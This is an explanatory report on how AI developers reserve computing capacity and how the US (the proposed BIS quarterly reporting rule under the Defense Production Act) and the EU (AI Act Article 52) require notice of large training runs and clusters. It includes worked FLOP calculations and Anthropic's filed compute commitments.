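# Disclosure and approval of computing capacity reserved by AI developers

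## What it means to reserve computing capacity, and how it is measured

AI developers train large models, and then run them for customers, on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. Developers secure the capacity of these clusters, usually called compute, months or years before they use it. A reservation is a commitment that gives a developer the use of a stated amount of compute for a stated period. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and China, and drafters of AI treaties, have all had to consider whether an outside supervising body should learn of reservations and whether it should be able to refuse them. This body may be a government agency, a treaty body or an auditor with a recognised mandate.

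Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained why regulators look at compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to restrict. Chips are physical objects, so an outsider can detect a large cluster, deny a user access to it and measure its computing capacity. A small number of firms also dominate key steps in making the chips. Reservations are also useful to a supervising body because they are made before the model exists.

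### Forms and lead times

A developer can buy chips and run them itself, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does at its Colossus site in Memphis. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that this was the first cluster to reach 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in July 2024. A developer can also lease chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds five-year leases from Broadcom on Google's TPU chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In a cloud contract, the provider keeps the machines and sells their use, often with a minimum bill. Under Anthropic's contract with Google, Anthropic owes the difference if it spends less than the minimum, an arrangement lawyers call take-or-pay.

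The remaining form, internal allocation, needs no second party. Managers assign part of the company's capacity to one project, such as training the next model. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware noted that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. Only the developer holds the records of an internal allocation, whereas a purchase, lease or cloud contract also leaves records with a seller or provider, whom a supervising body could also question.

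Developers commit to computing capacity early because buying it late is expensive and some hardware is years from delivery when they sign. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter of 2026, customer demand outran supply and the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity. It told investors that this cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements, and it blamed the purchase for most of its swing from profit to an operating loss, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic expects its first capacity from the chipmaker AMD in 2027, and one group of Google chips between 2028 and 2031.

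Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. Anthropic therefore plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations.

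This is a forecast about revenue, and it need not involve a plan for any particular model. Erben and colleagues estimated that three to twelve months before training, a developer has design concepts, an approximate model size and the maximum compute available, and they rated the uncertainty at that stage as very high. They estimated that it has a final configuration only in the last two weeks or so. If a supervising body demanded a detailed justification when the contract was signed, the developer might well not know enough yet to give one.

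### The size of the commitments

Reuters saw the confidential prospectus for Anthropic's share offering and reported on 29 September 2026 that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that sum was non-cancelable or due regardless of usage. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft totaled roughly $414 billion, which matches that share. Most of the rest was for an agreement with xAI, largely cancelable on 90 days' notice. Several amounts had risen by the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October.

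| Partner | Draft seen by Reuters | Public filing, per Tom's Hardware | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | $161.2bn | None, except on default |
| Google | At least $111.1bn | At least $114.5bn | Only on Google's breach; minimum due regardless of use |
| Amazon | $110bn | At least $110bn | Only on Amazon's breach; minimum due regardless of use |
| xAI | Up to $84.5bn | Up to $120.5bn | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
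| Microsoft | $31.4bn | At least $44.9bn | Only on Microsoft's breach, or for undelivered portions |
| AMD | Over $20bn | Over $20bn, with no fixed dollar commitment | Only on AMD's breach |

Later totals are far larger, but they do not compare directly with the $518 billion. An amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due within a year, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Even this total is incomplete. The previous version's total of $895.4 billion left out another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026),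 a secondary account of the filing, reported that Anthropic could still terminate about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or that this portion depended on conditions not yet met. That share, a little under a quarter, fits reasonably well with the earlier 80%.

The speed of the growth matters to oversight as much as its size. Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancelable hosting and computing commitments at the end of 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that by early 2026 the company's total long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion and covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. The two categories may not match exactly, but a supervising body that received one report each December would have been unaware of most of that increase for more than half a year.

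Anthropic disclosed all this because it wanted to sell shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a company to describe its obligations more clearly, but it does not judge whether an AI developer should have the capacity. The disclosure is therefore close to a notification, intended for investors. It involves no approval and no rule on how Anthropic divides its compute. It also has gaps as a source for an AI regulator. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential filing, five amendments and the version published in October, and filled it in only on 2 November. The public filing gives sums of money but no percentage split by type of chip and no figure in gigawatts, and companies may redact sensitive terms from the contracts they file.

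### Notification, approval and allocation rules

Notification requires a developer to tell the supervising body about a reservation, but gives that body no power to refuse it. Approval requires the developer to get the supervising body's consent before proceeding. An allocation rule sets a minimum or maximum share of a developer's capacity for a given use, such as a minimum for safety research. The supervising body could enforce an allocation rule without approving or rejecting individual contracts.

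Whether a supervisor needs notification, an allocation rule or approval depends on its concerns. Sastry and colleagues separated three purposes of compute governance: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Notification is enough for a supervisor that wants to estimate how capable a developer's next models could be and have assessors ready for them. An allocation rule makes sense for one that accepts the total amount of computing capacity but wants more of it to go to beneficial work, or wants to slow AI progress. (Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" more broadly, to include redistributing compute across and within countries.) Approval falls under enforcement. One mechanism they explored is multiparty control, under which a developer would need other parties' agreement to start a risky training run.

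They did not all agree on which mechanisms would be desirable. They warned that compute governance could leak commercially sensitive information and concentrate power, and they advised using compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. The danger of leaks already arises with notification. Concentration of power is a much more serious danger with approval, because the office that decides who may have compute also decides, to some degree, who may compete.

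Approval is also difficult to time. If the supervising body refuses a training run after the developer has signed a take-or-pay contract, the developer must pay for idle chips or find another use for them. A refusal costs the developer least before it signs, but that is also when it can say least about what it will train. A regulator can require approval for the training run rather than the contract, but the developer will then have already committed the money when it applies, giving it a strong reason to press for approval.

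### Capacity and intention

Even a complete notification shows only what a developer could do with its computing capacity. SpaceX, whose AI unit is now xAI, said in its prospectus that it could use its clusters for its own models or sell access to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). At the time, it was training its Grok 5 model at the second Colossus site. It had also just agreed to give Anthropic capacity across both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, on terms that let either party leave on 90 days' notice. Techopedia reported that Anthropic's Tom Brown then announced that the company was "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", which means running finished Claude models for users there. Chips at a site that xAI operates were therefore serving a competitor's customers. A notification about capacity of this kind goes out of date quickly unless the developer has to correct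 it.

A reservation for one huge connected cluster is better evidence of a planned training run than a reservation for the same number of chips scattered over twenty cities. Erben and colleagues argued that very large clusters are useful mainly for training, because developers can serve customers more efficiently from smaller sites in many places. That is plausible as a general tendency, but there are exceptions. When Anthropic was short of capacity, it ran Claude on Colossus, a very large cluster.

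A supervisor also cannot safely assume a fixed split between serving customers and other uses. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. In the later period, at least $5.9 billion of about $8.9 billion went to training, research and internal use.

### Two formulas for training compute

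Laws and proposals usually measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Erben and colleagues set out two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second. For an H100, it is close to 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit number format common in training, and about twice that in an 8-bit format. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months.

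The second formula starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six, which is the multiplier in the formula. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

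The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, and PPC Land reported that the EU's 2025 guidelines accept either kind of estimate within a 30% error margin. The hardware formula suits reservations better because a contract specifies chips and dates. It also requires developers to disclose less sensitive information, since they tend to guard model designs and dataset sizes more closely than utilisation rates. However, it cannot separate two jobs that share the same chip.

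### A worked reservation

Take an invented developer that reserves 100,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and expects 40% utilisation. If it puts every chip on one training run, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, enough to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in 11 days. By the second formula, the whole reservation would be enough to train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 52 trillion tokens. That training run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold in EU law, after about 3 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the US reporting plan, after about 29 days.

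| Use of the 100,000 chips | Training compute in 90 days | Passes 10²⁵ after | Passes 10²⁶ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All train, 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days |
| All train, 60% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 2 days | 19 days |
| All train, 20% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6 days | 58 days |
| Half train, half serve customers, 40% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6 days | 58 days |
| Half train, half serve customers, 20% utilisation | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 days | Not within the 90 days |

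These assumptions hardly matter for the lower threshold. Any serious training run on this cluster crosses 10²⁵ within a fortnight, so a supervising body can learn most of what it needs from the reservation alone. Whether a run crosses 10²⁶ depends on facts that are not in the contract. The run stays below that threshold if utilisation is low and half the capacity goes to customers, but switching to the 8-bit format at the same utilisation would put it above.

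The developer could also divide the cluster among four separate models. Each would use about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so none would reach 10²⁶, although the reservation and the electricity bill would be much the same. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warned that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes of this general sort. Erben and colleagues considered developers who merge several trained models into one. They recommended counting only the largest component, for practicality, but conceded that a developer might use the rule to hide compute. Under that rule, a model merged from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

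## The US plan for quarterly reports on planned training and clusters

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from a US plan to make companies report large training runs and clusters in advance. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, would have to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster would have to disclose its existence, location and total computing power.

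Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS began on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing or planning such models. The news agency AP reported the start of the scheme three days later (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). By September, BIS had received its first answers from major developers and compute providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

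The survey was a one-time exercise. Commerce published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September that would have required quarterly reports. The rule would have required notification only, with no power of approval for BIS and no allocation rule.

### The quarterly procedure

Two activities would have triggered a notice. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. (BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where the order set a threshold of 10²³.) The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Link speed matters because chips that share a training run must constantly exchange results. A company had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months.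 The procedure then ran as follows:

1. The company emails BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October and identifies what it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company answers all of them within 30 calendar days.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company resubmits within 14 days of hearing so from BIS, and again if gaps remain.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company replies within seven days, though it may ask for longer.
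5. When the company no longer has anything to report, it sends a statement to that effect for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

A company that trained one very large model and then left the field would therefore have kept writing to BIS for almost two years.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It did not explain why the range was so wide when it already had survey answers. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which would have been a minor burden for companies of this size.

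### Where the cluster trigger falls

The cluster trigger used peak speed, so utilisation did not matter. At the H100's two peak speeds, the trigger works out as:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips (16-bit)

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 chips (8-bit)

The rule did not say which number format to use. It counted integer and floating-point operations alike, treated a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and excluded sparsity, a technique in which chips skip zeros to reach higher speeds. The words "theoretical maximum" favour the faster format, at least where a developer can train in it. In that format, the hypothetical reservation of 100,000 chips has a peak of 2 × 10²⁰, twice the trigger. In 16-bit format, its peak is almost exactly at the trigger, and the rule applied only above it. The choice mattered in practice in September 2024, because xAI's Colossus had reached 100,000 H100s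 only two months earlier.

A cluster at the trigger of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at full speed, would take 1,000,000 seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or 11.6 days, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days, the same as the invented reservation. The cluster trigger therefore covers machines that could pass the training threshold in about a month, whatever their owners intend to do with them.

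Covering clusters as well as training runs helps with the loophole of splitting a reservation among several models. If the invented developer trains four models instead of one, none of the runs requires a notice, but the cluster still does if its peak is above 10²⁰ operations per second. The developer could instead divide the hardware into two groups of 50,000 chips connected only by slow links. On the 16-bit reading, neither group would reach the cluster trigger, but a single large run across both would still count. To avoid notifying BIS altogether, the developer would have to split both the hardware and the models. That would be much more inconvenient for a company that wants one very large model than for one that wants several smaller ones.

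Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), another law firm's summary, noted that the executive order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed raising it to 300, which would have excluded large clusters with link speeds between the two.

### A cluster due in September

Suppose the invented developer expects to receive its 100,000 chips on 1 September and plans to start training that day. The table shows the fastest possible exchange with BIS if the plan is interpreted so that the cluster is above the trigger.

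| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The notice covers plans up to 15 July, so it leaves out the cluster |
| 15 April | The notice covers plans up to 15 October and must include the cluster and the training run |
| 15 May | Answers fall due, if BIS sent its questions on 15 April |
| 29 May | Corrected answers fall due, if BIS reported gaps on 15 May |
| 5 June | Clarifications fall due, if BIS asked for them on 29 May |
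| 15 July | The second notice covers plans up to 15 January |
| 1 September | The chips arrive and training starts |
| About 30 September | The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
| 15 October | The third notice falls due |

BIS would first hear of the cluster four and a half months before it arrived, and could have full answers almost three months before. But BIS had no deadlines of its own, so the exchange could easily take longer. When a company plans any activity well ahead, BIS gets the first notice three to six months before the start.

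How much BIS would learn in that time is less certain. If the developer settles the model's final configuration only about two weeks before training, as Erben and colleagues would expect, that would be in the second half of August, between the July and October notices. By 15 October the run would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS would therefore have had a good description of the cluster in spring but only a rough description of the model, unless it sent further questions in late summer.

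The schedule also depends on the plan existing in April. If the developer signed a short-term contract on 20 July for chips in September, its first notice would be due on 15 October, six weeks after training began. Anthropic's short-term purchases in 2026 suggest that such cases would not be rare. If a developer books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, the April notice comes seven to 13 months after it signs the contract, when a take-or-pay commitment may already bind it.

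Who had to file the notice depended on how the developer reserved the computing capacity. A developer that bought its own chips clearly acquired a cluster, but the rule did not make clear whether a cloud customer "acquires" a cluster by renting one. Wilson Sonsini described the duty as covering cloud providers that supply AI developers. Under that reading, BIS would have learned of the cluster from the provider and of the training run from the developer, and would have had to match the two. A company that allocated its existing capacity to an internal project had to file a notice only if the project was a training run above 10²⁶ operations. The rule covered US companies, including their foreign branches, so they could not avoid it by building abroad.

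### No justification and no refusal

After a notice, BIS had to ask about four topics: training activities and how the company protected them; who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how they secured them; the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws; and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. None of these requires a developer to explain why it needs 100,000 chips rather than 50,000. The list also omits the location and total computing power of a cluster, which the executive order had required.

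The list was open-ended, so BIS could also have asked for the location, the computing power and the reasons. But it would have had no standard for judging the reasons and no way to act on poor ones. A developer would have complied in full by replying within 30 days, even if its reason was that it wanted a larger model than its competitors.

BIS said the information was vital for ensuring that AI systems meet strict standards of safety and reliability. The proposed rule set no such standards, so any effect on safety depended on what the government did with the reports. Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later policy and thought they might lead to licensing controls on AI. But BIS also wrote in the proposal that the government might need to stimulate model development. The text did not commit the government to requiring approval, though a developer could reasonably have worried that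 notification was a first step towards it.

The penalties were modest. According to Mayer Brown, failure to report could lead to compulsory process and potentially a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year's imprisonment. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for xAI's capacity, so a $10,000 fine would equal about 20 seconds of those payments. The possibility of prison was probably the stronger deterrent.

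### The Defense Production Act

Commerce took its authority from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 amid supply concerns during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

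BIS therefore had to connect AI models with national defense. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve these products further. Other countries are integrating such models into their defenses, so US suppliers need access to the models to keep up. The government must know which companies are building the models or have the hardware to do so, and whether the models are reliable and secure. It also needs the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, because adversaries might use the models, for example to develop weapons.

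This argument easily supports counting companies and clusters, which is close to an ordinary industrial survey. BIS had long used section 705 to ask manufacturers about employment, supply chains and production. Test results on biological weapons are less like those surveys, and BIS needed the point about adversaries to justify asking for them. The open-ended duty to report plans every quarter was also new, replacing a study with an end date.

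The 2024 rule relied only on the Act's power to gather information, but the Act also contains much stronger powers. Under Title I the president can, after making certain findings, require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work. In February 2026 defense officials threatened to invoke the Act to give the military wider use of Anthropic's products without the company's consent. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quoted Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who said that nobody had ever used the law to dictate a company's terms of service. If a developer reports a cluster under the Act, the government might later claim priority on it.

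Section 705 also prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing the information it collects, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The maximum fine for breaching this duty is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The protection is fairly strong against competitors and the press but weaker inside government, because BIS conducts its surveys at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department, which may also be a developer's customer.

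BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Under the draft, companies would send their first notice by email, and later instructions would set the form of their detailed answers.

### Public comments

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the storage of data and the thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

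The uncertainty over number formats and the scope for splitting give that objection some force. The proposal partly answered it, because the order directed Commerce to update the thresholds as technology advanced. A company with a harmless model above the threshold would have spent some hours on a questionnaire and could have carried on training. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold would have been worse, because BIS might have heard nothing about it. If BIS had also been able to refuse a training run, both kinds of error would have been serious.

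US agencies normally reply to comments when they publish a final rule. Commerce never published one, so commenters did not get that reply.

### After the order's repeal

President Donald Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the rule. The Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This was probably a leftover entry and not a sign that BIS meant to finish the rule.

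It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposed rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the rule as pending or withdrawn. But the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so it might omit a domestic reporting duty in either case. The question has little practical importance because a proposed rule is not binding.

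That summary lists no replacement. The nearest entry concerns risks from certain data center transactions, and Commerce does not expect to act on it within a year. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would create a subcommittee to study emerging technologies, including AI, but CRS's overview mentions no duty for developers to report training runs or clusters. Other 2026 bills would go further than the old plan by letting the government block training. On this evidence, US developers have no standing federal duty to give notice of a large training run or cluster.

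Commerce could probably start again without a new law. Section 705 and the delegation to Commerce do not derive from the repealed order, and BIS ran its January 2024 survey before proposing any rule. The modernization bill would strengthen this power by raising the maximum fine for failing to report from $10,000 to $100,000, with the same increase for breaches of confidentiality.

The power depends on Congress renewing the Act. CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that continue if the Act expires, and section 705 is not among them. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September, according to CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap law that Trump signed in early September extended it again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among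 projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Authority under that law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts first, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The bill would extend the Act to September 2031.

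## The EU duty to notify before a large model is trained

The EU has a duty in force similar to one that the United States planned and dropped. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires a company to tell the European Commission about any general-purpose AI model that passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Commission cannot refuse the training run, the company need not wait for an answer before it starts, and there is no allocation rule.

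A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently perform many distinct tasks. If such a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it is among the most capable in existence and therefore poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm to health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission learns from the notice which companies owe these duties.

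### The two-week rule

Article 52 requires the provider to notify "without delay" and within two weeks. The period starts when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this early notification by explaining that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold.

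Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if a later estimate reaches the threshold. Notice may be due as soon as the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, even if this is not certain. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

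The Act has no counterpart to the US cluster trigger, so the hypothetical developer would not have to notify the Commission if it reserved its 100,000 chips purely to serve customers. The duty also covers companies outside the EU that supply models there. But the guidelines refer to models that a company trains "with a view to placing" them on the EU market, so a developer that trained a model only for its own use outside Europe would probably not be covered.

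### What counts towards 10²⁵

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute for later fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission does not count compute for model testing, failed experiments, or exploratory research that only adds to the staff's knowledge.

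It can be hard to tell from a reservation how much of the compute will count toward the notification threshold. Generating training data uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' requests, so capacity that appears to be for customers may partly count. A developer could also use a very large reservation for research without having to notify, because only the compute that goes into a particular model counts.

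The Commission was stricter than its advisers on models built from existing ones, for example when a developer joins ten trained models as parts of a larger one. Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre gives their own views and not official policy, would count only the compute used to train the largest part. Under the guidelines, providers should include the compute that trained the combined weights. On that reading, ten parts trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each make a model that counts as 10²⁶ FLOP. When a developer instead merges separately trained models into a single set of weights, Erben and colleagues would also add up the compute, counting any shared base model once. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever the number format. If the invented developer trained in the 8-bit format at the same utilisation, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about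 a day and a half instead of three days.

### Six moments at which a developer could know

The Act does not specify when a developer "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues identified six moments that could count. The last column shows how they apply to the invented developer, which starts training on 1 September.

| Moment | Timing | What the developer has | Drawback of notifying then | Invented developer |
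|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, maximum compute | Very high uncertainty | Previous September to 1 June |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimates still quite uncertain | 1 June to 1 August |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Architecture and settings tested on smaller runs | Method may still change | 21 July to 18 August |
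| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare | 18 August to the end of the month |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention | 1 September |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact total | Too late for prevention | 30 November |

They preferred the moment of resource commitment, which they considered the earliest practical point at which the developer's knowledge is reasonably certain. By then the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. "Commitment" here means internally assigning chips to the run, which may happen more than a year after the purchase or cloud contract.

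The study gives inconsistent lead times. Its executive summary places sufficient certainty one to three weeks before training and the final compute allocation three to four weeks before, while the body gives two weeks at most. The study attributes the general uncertainty to how little AI companies publish about their development process. The summary also proposes a fuller submission once training ends and another when the model is final.

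Whether such late notice is a problem depends on what the Commission wants to do with it. The Commission cannot test a model before it exists. Erben and colleagues gave the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up an evaluation and so must be notified at least four weeks before the model is complete. The hypothetical run lasts 90 days, so even notice on the first day would leave plenty of time to set up an evaluation, but almost none to discuss whether the run should happen at all.

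Their preference also makes most sense for a model whose total is close to the threshold. The hypothetical reservation could supply 31 times the threshold amount of computation. About 3,200 of the 100,000 chips, running for the full 90 days at 40% utilisation, would be enough to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. Once a developer has decided to train its next leading model on this cluster, it knows the model will cross the threshold, even if it won't know the model's size or exact total until much later. Under the "reasonably likely" standard, its notice could be due months before training. The Commission would struggle to prove that notice was due so early, however, because the evidence would be in the developer's internal plans.

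The date on which the developer accepts that it knows makes a large difference:

| Developer knows on | Latest date for the notice | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, when planning the run | 15 June | None |
| 18 August, when it commits the chips | 1 September | None |
| 29 August, if it commits them late | 12 September | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 September, when the run crosses 10²⁵ | 17 September | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

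The last row covers a developer that did not make the advance estimate the guidelines call for. In the row above it, the developer followed the guidelines, but the Commission could still learn of the run after the run had used as much compute as it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. Under the US plan, BIS would have received a notice by 15 April.

Splitting the reservation among several models would not help the developer much. Four models of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would have stayed below the US threshold for training runs, but all four would require a notice in the EU. The developer would have to train at least 32 equal models to keep each one below 10²⁵ FLOP.

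### Continuous training

The six moments assume that a model has one main training run with a start and an end. Erben and colleagues warned that this may not last. A developer could keep updating the same model indefinitely, so that compute builds up without any single decision to commit it. A developer could also add a large second training stage to an existing model. This would need no new architecture and perhaps fewer scaling experiments, so several of the early moments would merge or disappear. They estimated that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later stages.

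A developer might continuously update a model that has already used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, running 1,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation. The updates would add about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, so the model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after 58 days. No event would mark the crossing, and the developer may never have reserved chips for the updates, since 1,000 chips are only 1% of the invented cluster.

For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggested that the duty should begin when the developer commits to a training regime that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period. They did not propose a length for that period. The developer in the example would have to notify at the outset if the period were three months, but not if it were one month.

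The European Commission instead addressed the problem through its definition of a model. Under that definition, a model begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same provider, even after release. Providers below the threshold must therefore keep a running total of the compute used for as long as they develop the model. This allows them to identify a gradual crossing of the threshold, though possibly only shortly before it happens. The definition also seems to let a provider that has notified once keep adding compute to that model without a new Article 52 notice. The provider must still assess the model's risks throughout, but the Commission could be left with a compute figure that is several times too low.

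### What the notice contains

The Commission asks only that a notice give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The hypothetical developer could write "3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP" and briefly describe its chips, dates and expected utilisation.

Erben and colleagues recommended much more. At the moment of resource commitment, they argued, a developer has five kinds of evidence that would let the Commission check the estimate:

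1. The capacity assigned to each phase of training, including the number and type of chips and, if the run spans several sites, perhaps the network between them.
2. The expected efficiency, including the utilisation measured in smaller experiments and the number format.
3. The method of estimation and its assumptions, such as the architecture, the training recipe, the size of the dataset and the expected rate of hardware failures.
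4. The shortest and longest durations that the developer plans for.
5. The timeline, with the main milestones and the expected completion date.

They noted that Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models already contains most of this, although it lacks full details of the training data and a specific timeline. They added that the amount of documentation should be proportionate to what the regulator needs to verify.

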